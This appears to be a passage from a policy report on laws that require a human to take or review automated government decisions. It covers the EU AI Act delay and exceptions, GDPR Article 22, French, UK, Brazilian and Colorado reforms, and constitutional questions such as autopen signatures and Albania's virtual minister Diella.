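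### The arguments over delay

The official reason for the delay is that the technical specifications, the Commission's guidance and the national authorities that each government had to set up were all late. Standards bodies were supposed to write the specifications, which would turn the Act's general requirements into rules that a company could follow and an inspector could check. According to the preamble, keeping the August date would have jeopardised the Act's effective application and raised costs without justification. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who presented the proposal, said it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

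The Commission was due to give companies guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026, but in June it extended its consultation on the subject to 23 July (iubenda, *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, 2026), ten days before the duties were due to begin. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most* (2026), thought a postponement was inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet. A duty that nobody knows how to fulfil can also do harm, because organisations may produce inadequate paperwork and then resist redoing the work properly.

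This argument is much stronger for Article 14 than for Article 26. A software company needs to know what an adequate override function looks like, but a benefits agency can appoint a competent officer, train her and give her the authority to stop the program without a European standard. The legislators postponed both sets of duties together, though they could have postponed the design rules and let the simplest duties on public bodies begin on time, at least where the provider's existing instructions made oversight possible.

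Digital-rights groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the wider package as a retreat from fundamental rights. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules. The delay burdens people whose benefits, visas or police files pass through the systems in the meantime, although they did not cause the standards to be late.

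National governments contributed to the delay. They had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Their ministers then voted in the Council for the delay, which the preamble justifies partly by the missing authorities. The delay also postpones the duties of their own police forces, benefits offices and immigration services. This is a bad precedent even if the governments did not plan it, because a body that is subject to a rule and also responsible for the preparations the rule depends on can gain time by preparing slowly.

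Unlike critics of the Omnibus who wanted the duties sooner, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act over-regulates and asks too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only postponed the problem. If she is right about the burden, complaints will continue after the standards arrive, and pressure to cut the duties themselves will grow as December 2027 approaches.

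The Council of the EU's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents the regulation as a step towards a more competitive Union and ties it to a broad programme of cutting regulatory burdens. The lack of standards is temporary, but the wish to reduce burdens on business will remain once the standards are finished.

A second delay is therefore a real possibility. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on one, because the legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on the standards being ready. The Commission had wanted to start the countdown to the duties itself once the standards existed, with the present dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council kept control of the date, so the Commission cannot move it alone. The advice is sensible for companies but weaker as a forecast, since the EU postponed its deforestation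 regulation by a year in December 2024, also on grounds of readiness, and by another year in December 2025.

### The exceptions already in the Act

The delay is temporary and applies to everyone. The Act also contains exceptions that only some authorities can use, but these have no common end date.

| Route | Who can use it | What it removes | Who must agree | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security exclusion, Article 2(3) | Any body acting exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The whole Act | Nobody | Unlimited |
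| Exemption from the two-person check, Article 14(5) | Police, migration, border and asylum authorities | Separate verification of a biometric match by two people | EU or national lawmakers | Until they change the law |
| Emergency derogation, Article 46 | Anyone with authorisation; police and civil protection authorities may start without it | The conformity assessment before use | The national market surveillance authority | While the assessment is under way |
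| Omnibus delay | All providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 altogether | Commission, Parliament and Council | To December 2027, or August 2030 for many existing systems |

The national security exclusion is the broadest. It depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so an intelligence service, an army or a private contractor can rely on it. Its main limit is that the system must be used exclusively for the excluded purposes. If a border force uses a surveillance system against foreign spies and also against people who overstay their visas, the Act covers the system. But the authority itself first decides whether the exclusion applies, often in secret, and the Act does not require it to tell anyone. A government that wanted to avoid human oversight of a sensitive system would have a reason to describe its purpose as national security.

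The exemption from the two-person check in Article 14(5) applies only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate, so a police force cannot exempt itself. The rest of Article 14 still applies, and officers must be able to understand and override the system. The weakness is that the exemption covers police and border authorities, the bodies most likely to search for people by their faces, and a wrong match can get someone arrested or turned away at a border. Once a country has legislated for the exemption, the firmest human check in the Act may apply there mainly to organisations that seldom use the technology.

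Article 46 is probably the mildest exception, though it looks like the most dangerous. In exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to public security or to people's lives, a market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products under the Act) may let someone use a system before it has completed its conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. In an urgent case, the police or a civil protection agency can start using the system and request authorisation afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

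Article 46 does not waive human oversight. The regulator may authorise a system only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements of Section 2, which include human oversight under Article 14. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have fifteen days to object. The American waiver in M-25-21, by contrast, lifts the human review itself. The risk in practice with Article 46 is that a regulator under pressure in an emergency will accept a hasty assurance about oversight.

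The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit duties in the AI Act, including Article 14, where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must first specify where this is the case, by August 2027, and either Parliament or the Council can block a limiting measure within three months. The power covers only AI in products, such as medical devices, and does not extend to Article 26, so it matters little for decisions about benefits or asylum.

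Whether the delay or the Act's exceptions do more to free governments from the oversight duties depends on the authority. An intelligence service gained almost nothing from the delay, because most of its systems were never under the Act. Benefits offices, tax authorities and schools have no exception they could use routinely, so only the delay gives them real relief. Because the delay covers far more decisions about ordinary people than the exceptions do, it is the larger loss of protection until 2030.

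If Parliament and the Council let the duties begin in December 2027, the exceptions will matter more from then on. Each new postponement needs a public vote, on a date that journalists and opponents know in advance, whereas the national security exclusion needs no vote. The delay also gives national parliaments sixteen more months to exempt police from the two-person check on facial recognition in recorded footage. Police forces do not need an exemption before December 2027, because the check does not yet apply to them.

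## Rewriting a legal right to a human decision: France, Brazil, the UK, the EU and Colorado

The AI Act's oversight duties have no track record, because most public bodies will not have to follow them before December 2027. Data-protection law has a long one. In 1978, France barred software from making certain decisions alone. The EU, the UK, Brazil and the US state of Colorado later adopted similar rules, and somebody in government has since tried to rewrite the rules in all five places.

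### France opens administrative decisions to algorithms

The French Parliament passed its law on computing and liberties in December 1977, and the president signed it on 6 January 1978. Article 2, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing a decision that judged a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person. But public bodies and companies could use a profile in these decisions, as long as it was not the "seul fondement", the only basis.

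The right to a human decision applied only to decisions that involved judging a person's conduct. A program that calculated income tax from declared earnings needed no official, but software that ended a claimant's payments because her habits matched a fraudster's profile did. In both cases, Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

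The French parliament reworded its ban on automated decisions in 2004 to follow an EU directive. The new text covered any decision with legal effects, but still only if the software profiled people or assessed their personality. It also treated some decisions as not automated, including those that granted a person's request. The original wording had lasted 26 years, and the substance of the ban lasted another 14.

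In 2018 the government of Édouard Philippe brought in a bill to fit French law to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It widened the ban to every decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not the software drew up a profile, and then exempted individual administrative decisions. An agency may now let an algorithm decide alone if it meets three conditions:

- The processing uses no sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.
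- The agency tells the person that an algorithm made the decision. A decision without this notice is void.
- The agency controls the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in plain terms, how it was applied to them.

Forteza (2018), in *Amendement N° CL237*, added the duty to explain. Paula Forteza was steering the bill through the National Assembly, the lower house.

The Assemblée nationale's *Analyse des scrutins* (2018) records 505 votes for the bill and 18 against at first reading on 13 February. The vote is weak evidence of support for automated decisions, because members were voting on a whole package that adapted French law to a regulation due to apply in May. The Senate was more resistant, and its law committee adopted narrower wording for automated administrative decisions, which Joissains (2018) had proposed in *Amendement N° COM-60*. The two chambers could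 not agree, so the government used its power to let the Assembly decide alone, and the Assembly did so on 14 May.

Much of the public argument concerned Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions. Senators voted almost unanimously to end the secrecy covering how teachers' panels sort applicants, but the Assembly restored it, according to Le Monde's *Parcoursup : le « secret des délibérations » sera maintenu* (2018). In June, the Constitutional Council upheld the exception for administrative decisions in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), and the law took effect that month.

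The one remaining guarantee of a human decision is that an algorithm alone may not decide an appeal to the agency. However, under the general rules of French administration, an appeal counts as rejected if the agency does not respond within two months. A claimant can therefore lose both the initial decision and the appeal without any official reading the file, and must then go to court to reach a person who is required to respond.

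The 2018 law brought some gains as well as losses. Tax and benefit calculations that had never needed an official under the old ban now fall under the duties to notify and explain. The condition on sensitive data also protects some people well. A disability benefit decision normally depends on health data, so the exception does not cover it, though a housing benefit decision may not need any health data.

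### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

France could write its exception because the GDPR allows it. Article 22, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

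Governments mostly rely on Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law. It lets any national parliament remove the ban for its own agencies by ordinary legislation, without EU approval. For a public body, the ban therefore lasts only until a parliamentary majority votes for an exception. Article 22 expressly gives people the right to human intervention when a decision is based on a contract or consent, but does not spell out that right for decisions authorised by law. The national law must contain "suitable measures", and legislators have some freedom in choosing them.

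The word "solely" is the other weak point. If an officer takes part in the decision, Article 22 may not apply at all, which gives an agency a reason to have an officer sign the decision but little reason to have the officer think about it. EU data-protection regulators have long said that token human involvement is not enough, but until 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on how much involvement takes a decision outside Article 22.

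The EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as an automated decision in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and treated the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the court rejected that argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation, because the bureau would not owe one and the lender would not have one to give.

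The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. Some lawyers had thought that it only let people object, which would put an agency at fault only towards people who knew about the right and used it. Under the court's reading, an agency that breaches Article 22 is at fault from the first decision.

The reasoning applies readily to government, although the ruling concerned a contract and a court would have to extend it to an official's decision. If a benefits office stopped payments whenever a tax office's fraud score was high, with an officer signing each letter, the score could be the real decision under the court's logic. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to signatures in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and dismissed. It found that Uber's staff had contributed little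 more than a symbolic act, so the dismissals counted as automated.

De Cooman describes a possible conflict between the ruling and the AI Act, which classes credit scoring as high-risk and will require effective human oversight of it. If that oversight means a decision is no longer solely automated, a person might lose the GDPR's protection because the lender obeyed the AI Act. De Cooman says this depends on whether the overseer intervenes in the individual case before the decision is made. The same problem could arise in a benefits office once Article 26 of the AI Act applies.

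### The Commission's attempt to reword Article 22

In November 2025, in the data half of its omnibus package, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The list would consist of the article's three existing exceptions. The proposal would also let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

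AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, concluded that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights network, objected in similar terms. The Commission presented the change as a clarification, which is partly fair, since a closed list of permitted cases can be as strict as a ban with the same exceptions. The burden would still shift in practice, because courts read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and may read a list of permissions more generously.

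Public bodies would gain much less than companies from the rewording, because the exception they use would stay about as it was.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was the first draft of the member governments' joint position. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the change to Article 22 appeared to be gone from it, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the proposal as "no longer present". This was a working draft, and EDRi had campaigned for the result it reported, so this is not proof of how the Council will finally vote.

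In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) noted that the two halves of the package had diverged sharply. The data half was still under negotiation in July, so Article 22 keeps its 2018 wording until Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

The delay to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed on the same day, became law in about eight months. It postponed duties that had not yet begun to apply, whereas the change that the governments seem to have struck out would have affected a right that courts and regulators had been applying for years.

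### The UK replaces the ban and gives ministers a say

After leaving the EU, the UK kept Article 22 in the UK GDPR, its domestic version of the regulation. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

The old text barred significant decisions based solely on automated processing, subject to the three exceptions. The new text generally allows them, but the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It still bans such decisions when they use sensitive data such as health records, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises the decision on grounds of substantial public interest. Under the old text, a British benefits agency needed a statute to let a computer decide alone. It now needs one only where it uses sensitive data, and the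 Social Security Act 1998 already allows computer decisions on benefits.

The safeguards depend on whether a decision is solely automated, meaning that there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Adding "meaningful" improves on the old wording, which left regulators and courts to say that a token signature was not enough. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises councils that human review must be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

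Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations providing that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in particular cases. A minister could declare, for example, that an officer who approves four hundred terminations a day is meaningfully involved in each. Those decisions would no longer count as automated, and the claimants would lose all four safeguards without any change to the statute's text.

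Ministers could also use this power to make the rule stricter, and there are reasonable arguments for having it. An organisation that cannot tell what counts as meaningful may avoid useful software or invent its own standard, and regulations can keep up with technology better than a statute can. Both houses must approve the regulations but cannot amend them, and the Commons last rejected a statutory instrument in 1979. This is therefore the easier of the UK routes in the table of thresholds, and it lets the government propose changes to a safeguard that is supposed to bind it.

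Government departments have cited human involvement when defending their systems. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, has called it a key safeguard in its use of automation to detect benefit fraud. Article 22D lets a minister decide whether the officials involved do enough to make a difference.

Both Conservative and Labour governments wanted this change. The Conservatives put nearly the same articles into a data bill that fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and Labour revived them within months. The Lords fought hard over the 2025 bill, but mainly about AI companies' use of copyrighted work.

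Article 22 had applied in the UK for about seven and a half years. Most of the Act's data-protection changes were in force by February 2026, but anyone relying on the new articles should check when section 80 commenced. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for regulations defining "meaningful" involvement. The first regulations will show how ministers intend to use their power to define it.

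### Brazil removes three words

Brazil's general data-protection law of 14 August 2018 applies to public bodies as well as companies. In its original form, Article 20 gave people the right to request a review "por pessoa natural" (by a natural person) of any decision based solely on automated processing that affected their interests. Unlike French and EU law, it did not ban any such decisions.

The words lasted 135 days. In December 2018, in his last week in office, President Michel Temer removed them through a provisional measure, an order that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress adopts it within a few months. The same measure created a national data-protection authority, which the country needed, so Congress had good reason to keep most of it.

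Congress adopted the measure in 2019 but added a paragraph restoring human review in a softer form. According to the veto message from the Presidência da República (2019), a natural person had to carry out the review under rules set by the data-protection authority, which would take account of an organisation's nature and size and the volume of its processing. A small company might therefore have faced lighter duties than a bank or a ministry.

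President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on 8 July 2019 at the request of the economy and science ministries, the comptroller general's office and the central bank. According to Mayer Brown (2019), the reasons were that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would complicate the assessment of credit risk, which would reduce the supply of credit and affect inflation.

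None of these reasons concerns a public agency. The government could have kept human review for public bodies while removing it for lenders and start-ups, and Congress's flexible wording would have helped. When somebody asked to see the advice behind the veto, the government at first refused, citing lawyers' professional secrecy.

Overriding a veto in Brazil takes an absolute majority in each chamber, 257 of 513 deputies and 41 of 81 senators. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, reported in *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* (2019) that Congress left the veto in place on 2 October 2019 and that another machine could now carry out the review. Congress did override other vetoes of the same law, and the official text, the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), notes that the restored parts later became law.

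The data law did not take effect until September 2020, so Brazilians were never able to use the right to review by a natural person that the president had signed into law. The remaining provisions still have some value, since a claimant can ask for a review of a decision and for the criteria behind it. But a program may do the review, and if it applies the same criteria to the same data, it will usually reach the same answer.

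### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the first US law to impose broad duties on the developers and users of high-risk AI (Holland & Knight, 2026). People could appeal a decision that went against them about, for example, a job, a loan or an essential government service if such a system had contributed to it. The appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible", unless the delay might endanger the person. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with misgivings and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

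Colorado's AI act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature, unable to agree on changes in a special session, moved the date to 30 June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April with a temporary restraining order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits. Both accounts may be right, because a temporary restraining order pauses enforcement without deciding the case. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that he would not enforce the original act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

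The legislature passed a replacement on 9 May, and Polis signed it five days later. By then the 2024 act had been law for 727 days but had never taken effect. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original effective date, unless xAI's challenge delays it.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law drops most of the original but keeps a few parts, including human review. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) contrasts the old framework, which would have required organisations to run risk-management programmes, with a narrower one built on notice, record-keeping and human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes a right to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an adverse decision, along with a plain account of the software's role within 30 days.

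On paper the new wording is as firm as the old, and perhaps firmer, since "meaningful" review is a stronger requirement than review "if technically feasible". *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US civil-liberties group, is more critical. It points out that the right applies only in some cases and that the law exempts many of the organisations likely to use such software. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a claimant who asks for a review and gets none cannot sue under it.

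According to DLA Piper (2026), Colorado's new act covers decisions on public benefits, including eligibility and renewal. It may not bind the state agencies that make those decisions, however. The 2024 act put its duties on people "doing business" in Colorado, a phrase that does not clearly describe a welfare department. An assessor needs to check how the new act defines those it binds before counting it as a human-decision requirement for government.

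In one respect, the Colorado law is stronger than any of the European texts. It applies when software "materially influence[s]" a decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), so an organisation cannot escape the duty by having an employee sign the result. The American memoranda on federal AI close the same loophole with their "principal basis" test.

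### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A state legislature can rewrite its own law, and the US Congress can override such laws in every state at once, which is called preemption. Congress has come close to considering preemption several times but has not enacted it.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband money. In the order, he criticised Colorado's act by name.

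An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The order mainly gave the administration lawyers and money to argue that state laws do conflict. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that federal law overrides acts like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority. A policy statement would not bind a court in any case, though a company could cite it.

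Pressure can work without any legal override. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican's AI safety bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Colorado's rewrite only partly fits this pattern, because the governor and local businesses had wanted changes since 2024 and the legislature had postponed the act once before the order was issued.

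Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have become narrower. A draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing such a suspension. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, applies only to developers of the largest models. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would not affect their rules for organisations that use AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the act a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

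A rule that a human must review a benefit decision binds the organisation using the software, so the FRONTIER Act would not affect it. Even Executive Order 14365 told officials not to propose overriding state laws on a state's own purchase and use of AI. A state law requiring the state's own officers to make certain decisions is therefore about as safe from federal override as any AI rule can be. Colorado's act was vulnerable to override because it also regulated private companies.

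The matter now passes to the next Congress. Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose Utah bill failed, told a Washington panel on 1 December that states had acted because Congress had not. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the industry's representative on the panel wanted one national standard and EPIC's director wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

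### The five cases compared

| Place | Original protection | Life of the original | Who changed it | What a person has now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | No administrative decision based only on an automated profile | 26 years as first worded, 40 in substance | Parliament, on a government bill | Notice, an explanation, and no appeal decided by algorithm alone |
| EU | No significant decision based solely on automated processing, with three exceptions | In force since May 2018 | Nobody so far; the Commission proposed a rewording | The original, which the Court of Justice has widened |
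| UK | The same as the EU's | About seven and a half years | Parliament, on a government bill | Human intervention on request; a ban where sensitive data is involved |
| Brazil | Review by a natural person on request | 135 days, none of them in force | Two presidents; Congress let the veto stand | A review, which a machine may carry out |
| Colorado | An appeal with human review, if technically feasible | 727 days, none of them in force | The legislature and the governor | Meaningful human review on request in some cases, from January 2027 |

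Brazil's change was the most damaging because it removed the human from the only stage where the law had required one. France and the UK narrowed the right by requiring a human only after a complaint, rather than at the decision, so a person who does not complain may never have a human look at the case. People who have just lost an income often find it hard to complain. Colorado's original law required a human only on appeal. Its replacement keeps that review and is better worded, but it covers less and takes effect later.

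The rights that had never applied were removed fastest. Two cases are weak evidence, and companies had strong reasons to fight both laws before they had to spend money on them. But a right that nobody has used has no claimants to object to its loss, no case law, and no officials whose work depends on it. The same is true of the AI Act's postponed duties.

Votes on these changes rarely showed how much support there was for a human decision, because most legislators were voting on broader laws. French members of parliament voted on a whole data-protection package, British members on a long data bill, and Colorado legislators on a complete new act. Only Brazil's Congress considered the question separately, when it voted on the veto, and it had put the right back into the law a few months earlier.

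The EU is the only one of the five places where courts clearly strengthened the right. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK had left the EU, though they may take account of it. Legislators can still limit the ruling's effect where it does apply. Within two months of the judgment, the German cabinet approved a bill to authorise credit scoring by statute under set conditions, using the same exception that France had used for its agencies. The bill lapsed when the Bundestag was dissolved early, before the 2025 election.

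## Human officers required by constitutions

The German cabinet could answer the SCHUFA ruling with a bill because the GDPR lets national legislators make exceptions. An ordinary bill could not remove a constitutional requirement that a human decide. Many constitutions seem to imply such a requirement by giving powers to presidents, ministers and judges, but few state it, because their drafters never imagined that anything but a person could hold those offices. The protection therefore depends on how judges and government lawyers interpret old texts, and they can change their interpretation without the votes that an amendment needs.

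### What the texts say

The US Constitution most clearly requires a human officer in the case of the president, who must be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and resident for 14 years. It sets no such qualifications for federal judges. Article III provides that they hold office "during good Behaviour" and that Congress may not cut their pay, and Article VI requires an oath. Tenure and salary protect a judge's independence, and the risk of removal discourages misconduct. None of these provisions would have any effect on a program, which is a good reason to infer that a judge must be human, though the Constitution does not say so.

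Article 92 of the German Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and Article 97 makes them independent and subject only to the law. German commentators generally take "the judges" to mean human beings. The explicit rule, that a judge must be a German citizen with legal training, is in a federal statute that the Bundestag could change by ordinary majority. Article 79(3) bars amendments that would abolish separate judicial bodies, but it does not mention Article 92.

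A human judge might still leave the reasoning to software. Colombia's Constitutional Court considered this problem in 2024, after a judge in Cartagena consulted ChatGPT in a case about a health insurer's duties to an autistic child. The court held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning. It let the ruling stand because it accepted that the judge had decided the case before consulting ChatGPT, and it told the body that runs the courts to write guidelines on using AI.

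The officer in the disability case has much less constitutional protection than a judge. The US Constitution does not mention her, so her defenders would have to rely on broader clauses, such as the Appointments Clause, which requires anyone who exercises significant federal authority to be a properly appointed officer. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that administrative patent judges could not make final decisions on patents, because no official confirmed by the Senate could review those decisions. The Court remedied this by letting the head of the patent office review them, though he need not review every one. By analogy, a court might bar software from making final benefit decisions, yet accept a system in which a senior official could reverse the software's decisions but seldom did.

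The other clause guarantees due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before an impartial decision-maker before a state stopped someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed disability payments to stop before any hearing, as long as one followed. Under the *Mathews* test, courts weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government, so the test would favour a cheap program that made fewer mistakes than the officers it replaced.

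Germany comes closer to a constitutional rule for ordinary officials. Article 33(4) of the Basic Law requires the state to assign the ongoing exercise of its sovereign powers to public servants with a duty of loyalty, but only "as a rule". Since 2017 German administrative law has let agencies issue fully automated decisions where a legal provision allows it and an official would have had no discretion.

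### The president's signature

Article I, Section 7 of the US Constitution provides that if the president approves a bill, "he shall sign it". In 2005 the White House counsel asked the Justice Department whether an aide could apply the president's signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature with a real pen. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), by the department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that an aide could.

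The office found no record of the framers discussing the word "sign", so it looked at what signing meant in law at the time. An English court had held in 1701 that a man could authorise someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, with the same effect as if he had done it himself. A 1677 statute had accepted land contracts signed by an authorised agent. The office concluded that the framers used the word in this sense, so a signature is the president's if he ordered it. It added that it was not suggesting that a president could delegate "the decision to approve and sign a bill".

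Not everyone accepted the 2005 analysis. Blackman (2011), in *In sum, the President’s use of the auto-pen*, quotes an article arguing that nobody, human or machine, may sign a bill for the president outside his presence. That condition would have practical value, because an aide who signs in front of the president has at least shown him the bill. In 2011, President Obama planned to have a bill signed while he was abroad, and he received a letter of protest stating that the practice "appears contrary to the Constitution". *What Does “Sign” Mean?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, replied that the letter did not show where the 2005 analysis was wrong, and that presidents also "return" vetoed bills by sending someone else to Congress with them.

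By December 2013, Obama had used the autopen for four of more than 700 bills, according to a reporter's count in *Undetectable Gun Act Renewal Signed With Autopen* (Blackman 2013). The White House cited the 2005 opinion, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel later cited it as authority in *Whether Bills May Be Presented by Congress and Returned by the President*, an opinion on sending bills electronically. The constitutional text had not changed, and neither Congress nor a court had approved the new reading. The stakes were low because an unsigned bill becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is still in session.

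On 17 March 2025, President Trump declared that President Biden's pardons of the members of Congress who had investigated the attack on the Capitol were void because they were signed with an autopen. Sherman and Jacobson (2025), in *Are Biden pardons 'void' because he used an autopen?*, rated the claim false. They cited the 2005 opinion and a 1929 government memorandum, neither of which requires the president to sign by hand. A federal appeals court had also ruled in 2024 that a pardon need not be in writing, according to The Express Tribune.

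Trump's second argument is more serious. He told reporters he was sure that Biden "didn’t have any idea that it was taking place", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls Biden Pardons ‘Void’ Because of Autopen Usage*. If aides had granted pardons that Biden never considered, they would have exceeded the limit the Office of Legal Counsel set in 2005, because the Constitution gives the pardon power to the president personally. The dispute would then be about whether Biden himself made the decision, rather than about the use of an autopen.

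Brian Kalt, a law professor, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that if the government ignored a pardon, prosecutors would carry the burden of showing that Biden had never approved it. They would probably find this hard to show. An 1869 ruling, often cited in Biden's favour, states that nobody can revoke a completed pardon. The judge in that case let President Grant cancel his predecessor's pardon because it had not yet reached the prisoner, but Biden's pardons were public and complete.

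Trump ordered an investigation into Biden's autopen use in June 2025 and in December announced that all documents signed with Biden's autopen were terminated. The Daily Signal's *What's Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?* points out that clemency may be the only open question, because Trump can revoke Biden's executive orders however Biden signed them. A source told CBS News that federal prosecutors in Washington dropped a criminal inquiry because they could find no "legal hook" (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). The Justice Department indicated on 5 March 2026 that it was still investigating, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026).

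Trump's own pardons raise a similar question. Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic lawyer, reports in *Trump Claims Former President Joe Biden’s Pardons Are Invalid* that seven of Trump's pardons appeared online with identical signatures before the Justice Department replaced them and blamed a technical error. After pardoning Changpeng Zhao, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Trump said he had "no idea who he is". The Constitution does not require a president to review a case himself, so he can pardon a stranger on an adviser's recommendation.

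The 2005 reasoning would also cover an AI system that applies the president's signature to each bill he has approved, but not one with a standing instruction to sign every bill it judges to fit his policies, because that system would be making the decision. The signature would look the same in both cases. A handwritten signature used to be simple evidence that the president had seen the document. The new reading kept his duty to decide but gave up most of that evidence.

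### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government gave the title of minister to a program called Diella, which began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the government's account in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The same account calls it Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Prime Minister Edi Rama had announced that it would take over decisions on public tenders to prevent corruption.

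The legal documents were worded more carefully. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama as prime minister, and a second decree three days later appointed the cabinet. Both made Rama responsible for setting up and running "the virtual minister" Diella, so a human being was legally responsible. Rama then had the system address parliament. The main argument of its speech, quoted in Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault*, was that the Constitution is about duty and transparency, not flesh and blood.

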